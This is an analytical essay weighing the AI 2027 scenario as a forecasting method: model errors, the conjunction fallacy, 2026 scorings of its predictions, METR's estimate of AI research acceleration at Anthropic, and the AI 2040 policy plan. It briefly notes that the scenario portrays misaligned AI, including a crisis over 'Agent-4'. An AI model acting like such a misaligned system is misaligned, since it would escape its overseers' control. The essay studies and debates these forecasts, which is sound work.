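The AI 2027 website also had a graph of time horizons curving steeply up to a superhuman coder in March 2027. When new AI models came out, Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions of it and pointed out that the new results fitted, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The curve did not come from the timelines model. Lifland had drawn a simplified version, in which each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to get 15% easier, and had run out of time to replace it with a real one. After titotal's critique, the team discovered that the simplified version was wrong too, because the code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

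The authors apologised, but argued that the error had understated their case. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached the same date, so the new results would have looked more impressive next to a curve the model had actually produced. They may be right about the direction of the error, but a reader who saw data points landing on the published curve could not have known that it didn't come from the forecasting model.

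How much these criticisms matter to the scenario depends on how much its authors relied on the model. One commenter on titotal's critique thought they had used it as a sanity check on beliefs they held for other reasons. This fits what Lifland told AXRP, that the date came from Kokotajlo's judgement. Another commenter found this a poor defence, because smart people's intuitions with matching graphs are a different kind of evidence from a trend that points to 2027 by itself. However, Lifland also said that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of the model.

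Lifland agreed that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to put a prominent warning on it, partly because he feared that readers outside his circle would then dismiss it. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The team has since added a statement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In the team's defence, the supplement had always shown three forecasts side by side, including one from FutureSearch with a median of 2032.

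titotal's deeper complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of a shaky model. The authors replied that everyone has to guess anyway. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, even if they refuse to name a number. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The practical value of flawed models*, took a similar line while calling the critique "phenomenal". Its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious. That seems the right way to use such a model. But few of the million visitors can have opened the code.

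### Twenty likely steps

The story's precision is also a problem, because a story with many steps is unlikely to happen in full even if each step is likely. If a story has twenty independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and AI 2027 has far more than twenty steps.

Real events depend on one another, and this can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is broadly on the course the authors expect. If it is, each of the twenty events is 98% likely, and if it isn't, each is 18% likely. Each event still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all twenty happen is now about 60%, because they mostly happen or don't happen as a group.

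This defence works only if the 90% was a judgement about each event in isolation. Kokotajlo takes everything so far as given and asks what comes next. If each step is 90% likely given the steps before it, multiplying is correct and the result is 12%, however closely the steps are connected.

The authors accept the conclusion. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible *at that level of detail*, and that many of the details were individually unlikely. They tried to give their best guess on the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, and then had to fill in the rest. This is reasonable, since the actual future will also be full of unlikely details. Readers have no reason to care whether the committee really votes 6–4. The 12% matters when a conclusion needs every step, and readers have to work out which steps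 a conclusion needs.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 as a whole would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet only makes sense for him if he is at least 89% sure. In a blog post, the AI 2027 team joked that accepting these odds was "criminal" and amounted to giving Kulveit money. Taken literally, that puts the chance of AI 2027 matching the earlier essay below one in nine. The bet can't separate the effect of detail on accuracy from the effect of an early date, because slow AI progress in 2027 would make the scenario's most important chapters wrong however well the rest was reasoned. A group chosen from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs of the day will decide who won.

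### Does imagining a future make it seem likelier?

Readers don't usually multiply probabilities, and a detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a 1982 conference, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The invasion and the break can't be more likely together than the break is on its own, but the typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the break. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made it because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, and a good scenario supplies reasons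 like this at every step.

Simply imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

Tetlock's experiments are closer to the present case because he worked with experts on the subject. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described asking specialists to work through scenarios of Canada's future, including some in which Quebec seceded. As they filled in the ways each outcome could come about, they raised its probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and otherwise forecast better. Their open-mindedness made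 them more willing to believe each scenario.

These experiments are a serious problem for the claim that scenarios improve judgement, but they don't show that reading AI 2027 makes people's forecasts worse. Someone who had never considered superhuman AI before 2030 might start at nearly zero, and moving up to 10% could be an improvement. Lifland told AXRP his impression was that many readers had moved in the right direction, by which he meant towards thinking that superhuman AI could come soon. No one appears to have published an experiment that asked people for probabilities before and after reading the scenario, or that gave a comparison group the same arguments without the story, although the scenario's large audience would have made this cheap to do.

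### How 2027 became the prediction

The title of *AI 2027* drew readers' attention to the date. The *New York Times* headlined its interview with Kokotajlo "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (the interview also appears as Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Lifland told AXRP that the name had contributed to people fixing on the timeline, more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

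Journalists had grounds for this reading. Around the time of publication, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his median was already 2028. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction of AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings". The note, which they could have included in April, states that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built and that their medians were somewhat later than 2027.

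The authors were also anchored to the date, because they had balked at rewriting the story for 2028. A forecaster can revise a percentage by typing a new number, but a long story is harder to revise, especially when its parts fit together well.

### One story or several

An obvious remedy is to publish more than one scenario. AI 2027's two endings don't go far enough, because they share the date, the single leading company and the theft by China. A writer called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion in AI research until the next decade. titotal wrote another, "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good follow-ups there were, given how many people had read the original.

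The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios of its own for advanced AI and placed them along two axes, each representing a major uncertainty. A reader of all five is unlikely to come away believing in one particular year. The axes also show which assumptions separate one future from another, whereas a reader of AI 2027 has to guess what would happen if, say, no company had a clear lead.

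A set of scenarios has drawbacks too. Almost any outcome will resemble one of the five, so without probabilities nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. Readers may also settle on the middle scenario, as Shell's managers did. When Tetlock's experts worked through several futures, their probabilities added up to more than 100%. They could at least have noticed this and scaled the numbers down, but a reader of a single story gets no such warning. The most useful version would probably be a small set with a probability for each scenario and for "none of these", which would combine the two kinds of forecast that Kokotajlo considers complementary.

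### Does a story about a race encourage one?

China's AI is misaligned in both endings of AI 2027, while the American AI is safe in one. Some critics therefore feared that officials would read the scenario as a warning about losing to China and miss the warning about AI. When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

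AI 2027 says that it aims for accuracy and doesn't recommend anything. In a footnote, its authors deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events don't happen. This answers a charge about their motives, but a forecast can encourage a race even if its authors don't want one. Inference Magazine's reviewer had a better objection, that the story exaggerates how eagerly leaders would race. In it, the American committee is "jubilant" at the chance of beating China. The reviewer thought real governments would be frightened, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent is dangerous, and would look for ways to verify what the other side had.

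Vance's answer is weak evidence that AI 2027 did harm, because officials in Washington had treated technology as a contest with China for years before April 2025, and he might have said the same without reading the scenario. He also treated a pause as an open question, which the authors could count in their favour. But because they chose to build the plot around the race, readers who remember only the plot will remember the race.

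### Which charges hold against the method

The coding errors, the misleading curve and the late note about the date are failures of execution or presentation. Other people could write a detailed scenario without them, and the authors have corrected much of this. The arbitrary growth assumptions are a fault of the timelines model, which a forecaster who gave only percentages could also have used. The race objection depends mainly on which story the authors chose to tell.

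Two charges are more serious. A detailed story tends to feel more likely than it is, and careful wording won't entirely fix this, because the causal detail that helps the writer find gaps also persuades the reader. A long story also takes a lot of work to revise, so its authors will be slow to update it when their estimates change. These problems don't justify giving up on scenarios, but they are reasons to take the probabilities from another source.

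## What 2026 showed: scoring AI 2027, revised dates and AI 2040

Kokotajlo's team never rewrote AI 2027, so its predictions kept their original dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the ones that had come due. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, less than three months after publication. OpenAI had reached that figure by October, after six months, so they scored this prediction 0.44.

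Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall, but the figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. They preferred the lower figure, even though it makes their forecast look less accurate. Their reason, which seems right, is that they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

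The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the website.

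Most of the descriptive predictions held up, but AI 2027 overestimated OpenBrain's lead. The story puts its rivals three to nine months behind, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart. This matters for the plot because a vote to slow down at one company achieves much less if an American competitor will have an equally good AI two months later.

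### Turning a pace into a date

In AI 2027, takeoff runs through the whole of 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Counted from publication in April 2025, that is month 21 to month 33. At 65% of the pace, it becomes:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

Takeoff would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same sum with the other averages gives quite different dates.

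| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | February headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the start by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. After they adjusted for this, their range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

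The conversion assumes that the 2027 chapters will run late in the same proportion as the 2025 chapters did. There is little reason to expect that, because nine months of revenue figures and test scores can't show how much AI will speed up its own development. Steve Newman pointed out that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect something slower and messier predict much the same events until very capable AI exists. Lifland thought there would be plenty of evidence before then, though he agreed that it would have to be interpreted carefully.

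### The missing speed-up

Newman also objected that the 65% average obscured the most important result. AI 2027 depends on how much AI accelerates AI research, and that item scored only 17%. He took this to mean that the speed-up had reached 17% of the predicted level, while test scores and data centres raised the average.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% figure measured the pace of change, not the level reached, and that they were being hard on themselves. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. They later thought that AI's help had started lower than they assumed but had grown about as fast as they predicted. Kokotajlo added that revenue reflects what AI can do in the real world, and that revenue had since risen above the forecast.

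This counters the claim that progress had almost stopped, but the speed-up that AI 2027's plot depends on is well behind schedule. The forecasters themselves estimate that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for spring 2025.

Outside graders were more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The SWE-bench Verified prediction had not, since the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker: One Year of Predictions vs Reality* rated 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. It reported that 51% were on track or better. Excluding the "emerging" and untestable predictions, the figure is 27 out of 31. However, none of the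 six labels means "wrong", so the tracker can only rate a failed prediction as behind.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their figure to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. The increase came partly from new evidence and partly from a change in what they counted. The AI Futures Project dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly been accurate.

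By August, the team could also grade the story's predictions for 2026. The early part, about automating coding, had held up very well. The next part, in which China wakes up to AI and begins to merge its AI companies, was "more of a miss", though China seemed to be around seven months behind, close to the predicted six. The largest error was about the public. A survey meant to track how much AI was on people's minds showed no increase, though the team suspected that it had picked a bad survey. Even so, the results resemble those of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which also did better on technology than on governments and society.

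### The dates move out and come back

The scenario's date stayed at 2027, but its authors' forecasts changed considerably. On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. FutureSearch, which had given the most cautious forecast in 2025, observed that the others had moved towards its date of 2032.

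The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved the forecasts earlier, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Based on METR's measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that second change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

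The August update added a method that avoids time horizons. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts 1 to leave the extra speed, and assumes that this extra doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a factor of 2 today, a factor of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling every five months:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That points to May 2028, or to November 2027 with the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

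This method, the time horizon method and a third based on company revenue gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But he had supplied the estimates for all three, and the team admitted it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Less than three months later, the same people were far outside their expected range.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

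A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

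The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on this scale at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), noted that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of what followed depends on the 80%, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

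Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (As a rough check, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.) Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of AI 2027. That lead depends on how the scenario's multiplier, which covers only better algorithms, is converted to overall progress. If algorithms contribute half of progress, as the scenario assumed, its multiplier of 3 in January 2027 doubles the overall pace. Anthropic would then be closer to on schedule than to five months ahead.

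A speed-up of 1.7 would require a much larger gain in the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Doubling the pace of overall progress means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast, since computing power for training isn't growing any faster. Finding them takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's guess for today was about ten. Anthropic's employees had informally reported about twelve.

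In the update, all six forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The six also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

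Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This second method is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and they had not worked out why the model had been wrong.

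### Does faster AI research lead to superintelligence?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will speed up research. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would then quickly surpass experts in every other field, because other fields may need data that nobody can collect quickly. METR's report contains no evidence about this, so it should not change their minds.

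This point mainly affects the 35–65% figure. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, so the more confident half of the November forecast still stands. Tadepalli's other arguments weaken that half more. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, one model would predict a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI.

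Tadepalli also distrusted the employees' reports. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of the team, which implies that AI made them about 1.3 times as fast. People who say "twelve times faster" may not mean what the calculation assumes.

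Even people who expected fast progress disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

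### What the scenario added

AI 2027 contributed little to the new forecast in November beyond the phrase "5 months ahead". The forecast came from METR's estimate, a few extrapolations and a probability model. The model's figure of "less than 4%" is more informative than "5 months ahead" because it shows how surprised its authors ought to have been. In August, Kokotajlo had used AI 2027's pace as evidence for his Automated Coder forecast, but this moved his date by only one month.

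He might have done better to trust this crude method more. At 75% speed, the story put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, whereas his own estimates for the simple coding method pointed to May 2028. By November, he expected an even more capable AI during 2027, which is closer to the story's date than to the model's, although nobody yet knows whether he is right. A story that covers revenue, chips and test scores together may be less sensitive to one bad assumption than a model in which a single parameter can move the date by years.

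The revisions also weaken the charge that the authors were anchored to the year in their title, since they first moved their forecasts later, to 2029 and 2032. The revisions are harder to defend on the research speed-up, which was the scenario's worst result in February but the main reason for shortening the forecasts in November. Progress probably did accelerate in between, but nobody measures the speed-up well, and part of the change may be measurement error.

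### From prediction to policy

The team had meanwhile begun to use scenarios to test plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The team's best example came from its own drafts, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the scene, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for that did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it, and this changed what it recommended for the present.

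Passing the test does not make a policy good, as the team acknowledged. A policy that fails in one scenario may also still be useful in another. In another of its examples, the team found that a law making AI companies liable for harm would not help in AI 2027's crisis over Agent-4. The same law might help a lot in a future where the danger comes from criminals misusing AI. The team conceded this, and warned that writing a scenario can make people too confident in it.

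Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented the finished plan in *AI 2040* on 9 July. They call it Plan A and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. In August, the team published tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, according to the AI Futures Project. Outside the team, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had already explored using scenarios to test AI legislation.

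Plan A's weakness is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argued that a stress test can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. He noted that the plan's authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Better monitoring doesn't help if there is no bargain that both sides want. To attract China, the plan offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

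Any recommendation has to imagine that somebody adopts it, so the low odds alone are not a fair objection. The bargaining problem is a fair objection, because the team says a scenario is for asking what each side would do next. The missing technology raises the same difficulty, because writing the story revealed the gap, but the authors closed it by writing a successful programme into an earlier chapter. Friedman pointed out that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of that work had not started or were not on track, while the story goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.
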